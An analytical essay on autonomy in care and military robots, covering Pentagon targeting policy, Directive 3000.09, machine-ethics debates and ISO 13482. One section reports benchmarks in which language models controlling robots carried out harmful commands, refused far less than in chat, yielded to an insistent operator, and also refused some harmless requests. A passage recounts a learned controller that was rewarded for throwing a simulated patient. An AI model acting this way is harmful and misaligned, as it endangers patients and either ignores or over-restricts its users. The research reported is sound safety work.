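American policy has moved towards giving software a larger role in targeting. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present people initiate them. The Pentagon expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, which the doctrine doesn't supply. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control.

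A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions. That may accurately describe who gives the order, but a program that picks out 20 cars from 10,000 for an analyst has already done much of the selecting, even if a commander later chooses one of the 20.

If software finishes a search in ten minutes that used to take three hours, the team could use the time saved to look for children or check where the driver works. But the doctrine's emphasis on a faster tempo suggests that commanders may come under pressure to fire sooner instead.

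In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects' uses included identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
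- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first result is partly reassuring, since a team should look for risks before deployment and some of the projects were at an early stage. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying. Software trained on footage from one place may do worse with another country's cars, clothes or weather, and nobody will know how much worse without ongoing checks. By February, the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of the ten posts it was allowed to fill.

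Even so, the pressure to deploy is increasing. On 1 October 2026, the US Army issued guidance to speed up the introduction of autonomous reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted by the Harvard Human Rights Clinic). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. It does not ban autonomous weapons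 or require a person to approve each target.

Developers have to test these weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before armed forces can use them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by a person don't need this review either, so it would not have applied to the Kabul strike.

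The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are, or other systems that are not weapons. A surveillance drone without missiles is therefore exempt. A program that only flags cars for an analyst probably is too, although this is less clear if it sends its results directly to a weapon. Other rules still apply, including the law of war, which binds the commander who acts on the information. But a program can supply most of the reasons for a strike without the review that an autonomous weapon would need.

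The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it by 3 September and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. No new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, though the Pentagon could have changed it without telling the public, as it did with its targeting doctrine that spring. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

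The companies that supply the software have also tried to influence how the military uses it. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an American AI company, wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump's June order also calls for contract terms that prevent suppliers from disabling or substantially changing AI systems the government relies on. Both sides have reasonable arguments, since a company knows its software's weaknesses but voters did not elect it to make military decisions.

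UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Even a strict treaty on weapons that choose their own targets might not have covered the strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul, where people watched the video and chose the targets.

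## Why more autonomy brings more morally salient situations

A robot that lifts a patient and a drone that films a street can both contribute to serious harm. The patient may have agreed to the lift and can usually object to it, but the people in the street may not know the drone is there.

| Job | Whom an error can harm | Whether they consented | Who decides at the moment of action | Whether anyone can undo an error |
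|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a patient | The patient, and a carer standing close by | Often, though she may change her mind halfway | A carer with RIBA; with AIREC, a recorded movement that a safety stop can interrupt | A poor grip just above the mattress, yes; a broken hip, no |
| Washing a patient | The patient | Often, though a man with dementia may only be able to assent or dissent | The program chooses each stroke | Missed soap, yes; a scald or a leaked recording, no |
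| Disposing of a bomb | The team, and anyone still near the bomb | The team accepted the risk; a clinic patient who can't move did not | The operator | Not after an explosion |
| Carrying a wounded soldier | The casualty | Only if he is conscious | The operator | Sometimes, if a second vehicle can reach him |
| Gathering intelligence | Anyone the camera films | No | Analysts and a commander | A wrong label, until someone acts on it; a death, no |
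| Killing the gunman in Dallas | The gunman, and anyone behind the wall | No | The police | No |

As in Dallas, a robot with very little autonomy can be involved in the gravest of these situations.

However, van Wynsberghe and Robbins claim that encounters become more frequent as autonomy rises. Whether that's true depends partly on what counts as an encounter.

### Meeting a situation and settling it

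A teleoperated lifting robot meets the same refusals as an unattended one, but a nurse at the console decides whether it stops.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of Corti, a program that listens to emergency phone calls. It estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's speech and breathing and shows the estimate to the call handler. Somebody's life may depend on the call, but the call handler makes the decision. In practice, the distinction between the program's estimate and the handler's decision is less clear if the handler is busy and follows the estimate every time.

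A robot *settles* a situation if its program determines what happens next without a person deciding, even if the robot doesn't recognise that there was anything to decide. For example, a lifting robot that fails to register "not yet" settles the situation by continuing to lift.

The number of situations a robot settles is therefore

situations settled = situations met × share not referred to a person

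In an invented example, a care home's robot transfers residents 40 times a day, and 1 in 50 transfers involves pain, a refusal or a slip. That comes to an average of 0.8 morally salient situations a day, or 292 a year.

| Arrangement | Situations the robot meets in a year | Situations it settles |
|---|---|---|
| A carer decides every time | 292 | 0 |
| The robot refers 90% to a carer | 292 | About 29 |
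| The robot refers none | 292 | 292 |

The robot meets 292 situations under every arrangement. If encountering a situation only means being present, greater autonomy directly increases the number of situations settled by the robot's program alone, not the number of encounters. For encounters to increase too, people have to use the robot differently once it no longer needs an operator.

The 90% in this example is also harder to achieve than it looks, because a robot can refer only the situations it detects. If it detects half of them and refers 90% of those, it refers 45% of the total and settles about 161 a year itself. The care home might believe the figure was about 15, because the robot's records would show only the 146 situations it detected, and it referred 90% of those.

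### How autonomy changes the numbers

People are likely to use a more autonomous robot for longer. When an operator has to choose a robot's every movement, each hour of robot work takes an hour of human work. Without that limit, a hospital can run the robot at night or buy several.

This is already happening with delivery robots, which hospitals are putting on more routes, according to the business news site PYMNTS. It gives the example of Clara Quakenbush, a medical assistant at a cancer centre in Indiana, who used to carry specimens to the laboratory 10 to 15 times a day. The walks took her at least 90 minutes, according to Arrive AI, a company that makes delivery robots. A patient who felt faint in the corridor could have asked her for help, and a robot that takes over her route may pass such a patient too.

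Autonomy also lets robots work in less structured places. The physical AIREC robot needed the bed, wheelchair and mannequin to match their positions in the simulation. If engineers remove that requirement, the robot can work in a bedroom where the wheelchair is in the wrong place and a grandchild is sitting on the bed. This makes the robot more useful, but it also means more people could get hurt.

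A robot's tasks can also become broader. A patient can refuse to be lifted by a robot that only lifts. If the robot also washes her and brings her medicine, she can refuse those as well, and she may see each as a separate decision.

Having fewer staff nearby affects the other part of the formula, the share of situations that the robot doesn't refer. A care home that buys a robot because it can't fill its night shifts may have nobody free to respond when the robot refers a situation. Robots don't necessarily lead to fewer staff, since Eggleston and colleagues found that they increased staffing in Japanese nursing homes. But a robot that can work alone gives a care home the option of leaving it unsupervised.

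Situations that no designer foresaw are a problem for both parts, because a robot has no specific rule for them and may not recognise them as situations to refer. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote Allen and colleagues, who link the need for "ethical subroutines" to machines that function autonomously in a wider range of environments. Their reasoning is that engineers can't predict everything a complex robot will meet or do. AIREC's engineers, for example, didn't set out to reward throwing the patient towards the wheelchair.

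The effects of these changes multiply. Suppose the care home's robot now does 60 transfers a day in less orderly rooms, so that 1 in 25 involves pain, a refusal or a slip, and it refers only half of these to a carer. It would then meet 876 such situations a year, three times the earlier 292, and settle 438 of them itself, 15 times the earlier 29.

The claim is plausible as a prediction about how people will use autonomous robots, but it need not always hold. A care home could buy a more autonomous robot and keep its hours, rooms, tasks and staffing the same.

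### Why sales don't measure encounters

According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), annual sales of professional service robots grew about sixfold in a decade, from about 41,100 in 2015 (IFR 2016) to almost 250,000 in 2025 (IFR 2026). Sales in 2025 were 24% higher than in 2024.

The sixfold increase is only a rough guide, since the federation's reports are hard to compare. IFR's *Sales of service robots up 30% worldwide* (2024) gives more than 205,000 sales for 2023. IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom* (2025) gives almost 200,000 for 2024 and lists this as a 9% increase, which implies 2023 sales of about 183,000, some 22,000 fewer than first reported.

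The discrepancy may arise because the numbers come from a survey. The IFR invited more than 900 companies to report their sales, and the companies that answer can change from year to year (IFR, 2025). The 2025 figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the IFR strongly discourages comparing reports, according to Europa Press' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The categories have also changed. Medical robots were part of the 2015 total, but IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists them separately, with close to 16,700 sold in 2024.

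Even perfect sales figures wouldn't show how often robots meet morally salient situations. Of the robots sold in 2025, 117,000 were for transport and logistics. A robot that moves boxes round a warehouse may go all year without meeting a patient, while the care home's single lifting robot would meet 292 situations. Sales figures also don't show how many hours, if any, a robot works.

Sales figures don't measure how autonomous robots are. Europa Press reports that about 7,000 humanoids were sold in 2025 and that they often need teleoperation. A person may therefore be choosing a humanoid's movements, even though it looks more autonomous than other robots.

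Renting further weakens the link between sales and use. IFR reports that more companies are choosing subscriptions or rentals to avoid a large initial payment. According to PYMNTS, Serve Robotics expects to earn $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital that runs Moxi, a robot made by Diligent. A rented robot can work in several places over its life, and sales counts don't include these moves.

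To count encounters, a hospital would have to record each time a patient objected, was in pain or nearly fell, and who decided what to do. As with unflagged drone footage, someone would also have to check a sample of transfers for anything the robot missed.

### What happens when a language model controls the robot

Robots with broad tasks must turn ordinary requests into movements, and engineers increasingly use *large language models* for this. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to produce answers, plans or commands. Several research teams have tested how they respond when a request or a scene is dangerous.

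In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) studied both discrimination and safety. To test for discrimination, they described a person to a language model and had it complete a robot's decision. GPT-3.5 gave blind and paralysed people a low trust rating as partners in a manufacturing task. A robot that acted on this rating could wrong a blind or paralysed person without touching them.

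In the safety test, four chatbots from December 2023 judged whether various tasks were acceptable for a robot. All four accepted moving people's mobility aids into a corner, although the instruction didn't mention permission. They all rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but two accepted taking pictures of a shower room every 15 minutes. The chatbots seem to have responded more to the label than to what the robot would be doing.

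These models are now almost three years old, which is a long time in this field. Azeem and colleagues ran the safety test only once per condition and didn't use a robot. They judged a system unsafe if it failed on a single prompt, as engineers might reject an aircraft part after one critical failure. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to deploy a robot, but it doesn't measure how often the robot would go wrong.

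*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models by having each control a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as pushing a patient out of bed or giving one patient another's medicine. On average, 54.4% of a model's responses broke at least one principle of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, as judged by another language model.

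Newer models did better. *Proprietary* models, which companies keep to themselves, also did better, with a median of 23.7% compared with 72.8% for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Extra training on medical material made no significant difference overall, so a hospital couldn't assume that a model with "med" in its name was safer.

The models had more trouble with instructions that sounded plausible, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, than with obviously harmful ones that few carers would give, such as pushing a patient out of bed. A nurse might tell a robot to ignore an alarm because she knows it is false, so the robot would need to know more than the wording of the instruction. Refusing every doubtful instruction would also let patients down, since a robot might then refuse a harmless request, such as fetching water. The models already refused an average of 11.9%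 of harmless instructions.

A model may also behave differently once it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent proprietary models on five dangerous tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, and between 18% and 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the type of control. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they commanded the gripper's position.

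In simulation, the models refused no more often when the researchers gave them a list of the objects, so difficulty recognising objects through a camera probably doesn't explain why they refused less as robots than in text. In the 174 real trials where they went along with the burner task, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although they raised these dangers in text. There were only five tasks, each with one wording, and one of them was stabbing a doll, which hurts nobody, so refusing it isn't clearly right. Still, the drop in refusals is large enough that a hospital shouldn't rely on a model's answers in conversation.

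In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested something closer to an unforeseen situation. In each of his 11 tasks, the request was harmless but the scene contained a hazard. For example, someone asks the robot to move anything that needs to stay cold into the fridge, and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture that doesn't belong there. In the main version of each task, the only safe response was to decline and tell a person.

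Six models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when they answered a question about an imaginary robot, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, one of which, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 2% to 80%. The three proprietary models showed no measurable increase, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Sun and colleagues. Both teams tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The tasks and the methods of control probably matter too.

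Alt put a hazard in every trial, so the 47% doesn't measure how often a working robot would meet one. It's more relevant to the share of situations that a robot would fail to refer to a person, but it needs careful interpretation even there, because some of the models objected at first. A scripted operator then insisted up to three times, and the models gave way about twice as often when controlling a robot as in conversation. In those trials the operator had a chance to decide and decided badly. Referring a situation to someone helps only if that person listens to the warning and has time to check it.

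### When autonomy prevents harm

People make mistakes too, and a more autonomous robot might prevent some of them. A carer near the end of a long shift can lose her grip or forget to lock the wheelchair's brakes. The expert who tried to lift AIREC's mannequin by remote control couldn't hold it reliably, so adding a human operator doesn't always make a lift safer.

Suppose a better robot halves the situations in the care home from 292 to 146 a year and settles them all itself. Carers who mishandled 5% of the original 292 would make about 15 mistakes. The robot makes fewer only if it mishandles less than 10% of its 146. These numbers are invented too, and a bruise counts the same as a broken hip. But a robot can be worse than a carer at handling each situation and still do less harm overall, because it gets into fewer of them.

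Better engineering can reduce slips and pain much more easily than refusals. A better grip won't change the mind of a patient who doesn't want a robot to lift her. As slips become rarer, refusals could make up most of the remaining morally salient situations, and they are the ones where a person's judgment is hardest to replace.

### Restricting the task

Engineers can also keep a robot away from most of these situations by limiting what it does. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go. Its designers may have no idea which move it will make next, but this doesn't endanger anyone, because all it can do is play Go. People similarly limit where they use dangerous tools, and don't normally use chainsaws in daycare centres.

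NEURA Robotics has taken this approach in hospitals. On 30 September 2026, according to PYMNTS, it launched a healthcare unit with a robot that moves empty beds. The robot can move around the hospital without having to lift or touch a patient, and no one is in the bed to fall out, feel pain or ask the robot to wait. The company's sales projection is that one robot could give staff more than 1,300 hours a year for patient care, or about three and a half hours a day, though the real saving may be smaller.

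If the care home's robot made 40 such trips a day and 1 in 5,000 led to a morally salient situation, it would meet about three a year. Even if it referred none of them, it would settle far fewer than the lifting robot that referred 90%. Giving a robot a narrow task can therefore reduce the number of situations it settles more than giving it a good system for calling a carer.

A few morally salient situations would remain. A bed is heavy enough to hurt someone who steps out of a doorway, and a robot that stops in the wrong place could block a team running to a cardiac arrest. Somebody also has to make sure the bed is empty.

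Hospitals may find it hard to keep the restriction in place. Once a robot can push empty beds safely, a manager will notice that it could save more time by pushing occupied ones. The mechanical job would be almost the same, but the robot would be moving people who might be frightened, in pain or unwilling to go. The hospital would need to treat this as a new use and test the robot again, even if the manufacturer could enable it with a software update.

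The restriction also limits how much the robot can help. A robot that moves only empty beds can't get the frightened patient from her bed to the wheelchair, so someone still has to lift her.

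## Whether a robot in these settings needs moral reasoning

A robot that lifts patients has to cope with their pain, fear and refusal. Some philosophers and engineers conclude that it must be able to reason morally. Others think it needs only good sensors, strict limits and a person who can take over.

An *artificial moral agent* is a machine that reasons morally about a situation without a person's input at that moment. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that this reasoning has to go beyond safety and security. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a widely used classification by the philosopher James Moor, who distinguishes four types of machine:

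- **Ethical impact agents** have effects that matter morally. A kettle that can scald a child is one.
- **Implicit ethical agents** behave well because their designers made them safe. A cash machine that pays out the right sum does what an honest cashier would do, but has no representation of honesty.
- **Explicit ethical agents** represent moral rules or duties and work out what to do from them.
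- **Full ethical agents** also have consciousness, intentions and free will, as adult humans do.

The practical dispute is about explicit ethical agents, because nearly everyone wants robots to be implicit ethical agents and nobody knows how to build full ones.

### The case for moral reasoning

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, two early writers on machine ethics, call artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". Scheutz goes further and describes building morally competent robots as "the only way to minimize human harm". Both argue that robots will face unpredictable situations, and that general moral principles may help when engineers have not programmed a response.

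The case for giving these robots moral reasoning holds only if moral principles carry over to new situations better than ordinary safety rules do. AIREC's early controllers threw the simulated patient because the reward didn't depend on how she was moved. A principle such as "avoid harm" would have helped only if the program also included the information that throwing people harms them, which engineers would have had to supply.

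Arkin's argument for military robots depends on a comparison with soldiers, who sometimes commit war crimes when they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A robot, he argues, would not rape or pillage, and because it has no life of its own to protect, it could hold its fire until it was surer of its target. *Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan, 2021) describes his design, in which an "ethical governor" checks each proposed action against constraints drawn from the rules of war. An "ethical adaptor" can tighten those constraints after an action has gone badly.

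A governor like this depends on accurate information. In Kabul the strike cell believed that Ahmadi was a bomber, and a governor given the same information could have approved the missile. But if a program had detected the child in the compound, the governor might have blocked the launch. Armed forces could also add such a check to a weapon that a person operates, so they could use Arkin's best idea without letting robots choose targets.

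### The Andersons' eldercare robot

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built a robot that chooses its actions this way. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they report a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid, and believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide what to do. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes versions in simulation and on a real robot.

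The design uses *prima facie duties*, which bind an agent unless a weightier duty overrides them. The robot has seven: to keep its commitments, stay ready for work, prevent harm to the patient, do the patient good, avoid leaving the patient without interaction, respect the patient's self-determination, and prevent long periods of immobility. It can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medicine, engage a patient who has been still for a long time, warn that it will call an overseer, call the overseer, or go and wait for a task.

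It chooses between these six actions as follows:

1. It reduces what it senses to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery is low or the patient has refused medicine.
2. A decision tree, which the Andersons derived from an ethicist's examples, converts these facts into scores for how far each action satisfies or violates each duty.
3. The robot compares the actions in pairs, using a principle that determines which duties prevail, and sorts them.
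4. It carries out the action at the top of the list.

In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) work through a case in which the robot has a full battery and has reminded a patient to take medicine, and the patient has refused. In the table, an action has a positive score for a duty it satisfies and a negative score for one it violates. The two duties not shown score zero throughout.

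| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Call the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning the patient and calling the overseer both rank above the other actions because they do more to prevent harm. The robot warns the patient because that intrudes less on the patient's self-determination, and the two actions otherwise score the same.

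The robot doesn't simply add up the scores. If it did, waiting for a task would tie with warning, at −1 each. The Andersons instead had a program called GenEth learn the principle from cases in which ethicists agreed which of two actions was better. In a simpler example, with only two duties, a robot has to decide whether to report that a patient won't take medicine:

reporting − not reporting = (1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (2, −2)

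The first number in each pair is for preventing harm and the second is for respecting self-determination. The ethicists prefer reporting here, so the program needs a principle under which two more degrees of harm prevention can outweigh two fewer degrees of self-determination. It starts with minimum differences so low that any action counts as better than any other. It then raises them until the principle rules out every wrong answer in the training cases but none of the right ones.

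For the eldercare robot, this produced ten alternative conditions, any of which can make one action preferable to another. Under one of them, an action is preferable if it:

- prevents harm by at least one degree more
- keeps commitments at most one degree worse
- does good at most two degrees worse
- is no worse at preventing immobility.

That condition puts no limit on the loss of self-determination. Suppose engineers added a seventh action, holding the patient down to give the medicine. If they gave it the same scores as a warning except for 2 on preventing harm and −2 on self-determination, the robot would rank it above the warning. An ethicist would probably object that restraint is itself harmful and change the score. Still, the patient's protection depends heavily on the actions and scores people choose beforehand. The actual robot can't force medicine on anyone, because the Andersons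 gave it no action for that.

An advantage of the design is that the robot's engineers can trace a decision to the condition that produced it and the cases behind that condition, which they can't easily do with a neural network like AIREC's. The Andersons also compare the machine's answers with an ethicist's answers to the same dilemmas, in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They think it would be unwise to let a machine work in an area where ethicists can't agree on how it should act. This demanding requirement might exclude a washing robot from the room of a man with dementia who refuses a wash, because carers disagree about how far to persuade him.

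The robot also starts reasoning after much of the difficult work is over. "Refused medication" is one of its ten yes-or-no facts, but a real patient may mumble, turn away or say "not yet". In a story by Anderson and Anderson, an imagined robot called ETHEL lets a resident postpone his medicine while he finishes a conversation, because little harm would follow. When further delay would soon leave him in great pain and he ignores a second reminder, ETHEL tells a nurse.

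*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) handles the same problem with simulated character traits and examples of good conduct. A resident can tell the robot to "snooze", and it waits three steps before asking again. After three follow-ups, its options also include recording and reporting the refusal. If its ethical software suggests several actions, the robot gives priority to the resident's commands. A resident might get more privacy from one design than from the other, so a care home that buys a robot with moral reasoning also accepts somebody's view of how soon to report a refusal.

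### The dilemma

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that robots like these are necessary. Their main argument against inevitability takes the form of a dilemma:

1. A robot in a morally salient setting either has a moral role or does not.
2. If people give it a moral role, that is their choice, and they could have kept the role for themselves.
3. If it has no moral role, it needs no moral reasoning.
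4. So the presence of robots in hospitals and armies does not make moral reasoning in robots inevitable.

Corti, the emergency-call program, supports the second step, because the call handler still makes the decision. The examples given for the third are the heart monitor in an intensive care ward and the microwave in a hospital kitchen. A therapy dog in a care home can also hurt a frail resident, and people train it to be safe and reliable without expecting it to deliberate about ethics.

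The argument shows that a robot doesn't need ethics merely because it is placed on a ward. It's less convincing as an account of how robots get moral roles, because the dilemma treats these roles as something people assign. An unattended lifting robot that ignores a patient's "not yet" has a moral role by default. The hospital may have given it that role without deciding to, and may not know that it has.

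The philosopher Fabio Fossa makes a similar point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply by eight writers on machine ethics. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, handing the whole task to an autonomous machine hands over the moral part too. On this view, the hospital has to choose whether to automate the whole lift, because it can't do that and keep the moral role. It could instead divide the task so that the robot carries the patient's weight and a nurse decides whether to go on.

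The Andersons defend a more modest claim than the one the dilemma attacks. They consider the need for machine ethics inevitable because companies are already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter morally. They reply that they never claimed people would inevitably hand every moral role to machines, and that they sometimes recommend keeping a person involved.

Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, responds to the therapy dog example by arguing that a resident would have a better experience if the dog could understand the resident's values and act on them. He wants care robots to adapt to individual patients in the same way, but only within predetermined situations. He would not want a surgical robot to change course mid-operation for ethical reasons, because the interruption could hurt the patient. His argument shows that moral reasoning could be useful in a care robot, but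 not that it is necessary. Alan Winfield, another of the eight, studies artificial moral agents as a scientific question but is sceptical about using them in the real world.

### When safety is not enough

Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster needs no moral reasoning. They reject the idea that safety is enough for every machine, and describe three sorts of situation where it isn't:

- **Someone will come to harm if the robot does nothing.** A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it won't pull you out either.
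- **The robot can't protect everyone.** A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to give it to one patient before another.
- **Safety conflicts with something else that matters.** A robot concerned only with safety might press a patient to take medicine that she has the right to refuse.

They also require that handing the decision to a person be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Their favourite example, a self-driving car about to crash, easily meets this condition because the car has only a fraction of a second to act. The medicine example usually doesn't, since a nurse can come and talk to the patient. Whether a lifting robot meets it depends largely on how the hospital is staffed. If a nurse is beside the bed, the robot can hold still while she decides. If the only nurse is two floors away, there is no time to ask her, but only because of how the shift was planned.

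Defenders of moral reasoning in robots also hope that it will stop people from misusing them. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) imagines a man in a care home who asks a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. It argues that the robot should consider the consequences, disobey if necessary, explain why, and offer an alternative where it can. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that such a robot would restrict people's freedom, and ask what it should do when an old woman wants a fourth glass of wine. Formosa and Ryan say that it should usually fetch the wine, as a relative would. That seems right, but a robot needs little moral reasoning if it nearly always lets competent adults decide what they drink.

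*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Partnership Principle, under which people may not give a task to an autonomous robot unless they reasonably believe it won't violate the obligations they would have if they did the task themselves. A nurse must respect a competent patient's refusal, so the nurse can't send in a robot that would ignore it. Tasks too ethically complex for the robot should stay with trained professionals.

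This principle is useful because it lets us judge a robot by what it does. A robot that reliably stops when a patient objects may satisfy it without representing any moral idea. But "do no harm", the rule Hutler and colleagues start from, is hard to apply to lifting a patient. They treat causing harm as worse than allowing it, and every lift carries some risk of injury, so a robot that applied the rule too strictly would leave the patient in her wet sheets.

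### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They fear that words such as "moral" will lead users to believe a robot cares about them, and they want machine ethicists to give better reasons for building such robots before companies go any further. The moratorium would protect the public while researchers continued to study these machines.

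However, weak reasons for making a product don't usually justify forbidding its sale. Justifying a moratorium requires evidence that these robots would do harm and that milder measures would fail. If the danger is that buyers will be misled, regulators could restrict what companies claim in their advertising. A moratorium on robots advertised as "ethical" would also be easy to evade, since a company could drop the word and sell the same robot. A moratorium on moral reasoning software might block a medication robot whose reasoning does little more than decide when to call a nurse.

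Their warning about language is still sound, because a relative who reads that a lifting robot is "moral" may feel happier about leaving it alone with the patient, even if it can only rank six actions.

In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and classed one as openly in favour of developing such machines, two as against and seven as neutral. The count is weak evidence of who is right, since one reviewer found the papers by following citations, but it suggests that the firm positions of van Wynsberghe and Robbins and of Formosa and Ryan are unusual.

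### When the patient cries out

Suppose a robot has its arms under the frightened patient and she cries out. An engineer could connect a microphone to the motors so that any loud voice stops the lift. The robot wouldn't need to distinguish a cry of pain from one of fear or a call to a friend in the corridor. This crude rule works well while her weight is still on the mattress. Stopping is then a safety function, and the engineer made the moral choice when deciding how readily the robot should stop.

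Once she is in the air, an immediate stop may be dangerous, so the robot needs more than one rule. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes a design that could express such rules. It adds an ethics module to a learning robot. The module derives obligations from morally relevant facts, ranks them when the robot can't fulfil them all, and uses further components to make sure that the robot complies. For the lift, two rules might be enough:

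- If the patient objects, end the lift.
- If she is off the bed, keep holding her until she has support.

The second rule would take priority. A robot that follows both rules is arguably an explicit ethical agent, because it represents obligations and ranks them. An engineer could also program the same behaviour as an ordinary safety interlock, and the patient would feel no difference. This looks like one of the cases where, as Formosa and Ryan admit, the line between implicit and explicit agents is unclear.

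The rules help less if she is crying out because the robot's arm is pressing on her sore shoulder. Moving the arm might relieve the pain but loosen the grip. The right choice depends partly on how much pain she would accept for a safer grip, and a nurse could ask her. A robot could ask too, but it would have to understand a frightened answer and know how much riskier the new grip was. AIREC has no touch sensors over its body, so it couldn't tell where it was pressing on her, and better moral reasoning wouldn't help until it could.

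Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that a fixed rule and a nurse within reach can handle the patient's cry during the lift. But a robot alone with the patient may face a choice that safety doesn't settle, as Formosa and Ryan argue. For now, that possibility is a better reason to keep a nurse in the room than to trust the robot's judgment.

### What a "safe robot" has to do

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather call good machines "safe robots". The International Organization for Standardization already sets safety requirements for personal care robots in ISO 13482, a standard it published in 2014. These robots include ones that fetch things, physically assist people or carry people. One of the first certified products was Panasonic's Resyone, a bed with a section that separates to become a wheelchair, so the user can leave the bed without being lifted.

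The standard asks makers to identify hazards, reduce the risks and check that their measures work. Much of it bears directly on a lift:

| Concern | What the standard addresses | What happens to the frightened patient |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Limits on contact that could injure | The arms shouldn't crush her shoulder |
| Stability | Tipping over, including while carrying a load | The robot shouldn't fall with her in its arms |
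| Stopping | Emergency and protective stops | Somebody can halt the lift, or the robot halts itself |
| Autonomous decisions | Wrong decisions that create a hazard | The robot shouldn't mistake a table for the wheelchair |
| Consent | No test of whether she agreed | The robot could lift her safely after she said "not yet" |
| Dignity | No test of exposure or humiliation | Her gown could ride up during a compliant lift |

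The standard has an important gap for hospitals because it excludes robots that are medical devices, which have to meet other rules. It also excludes military robots. ISO has been revising the 2014 edition, and its draft extends the title from personal care robots to service robots, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate refers to. Wider coverage would bring more machines under the safety requirements, but the standard still wouldn't test how a robot handles consent.

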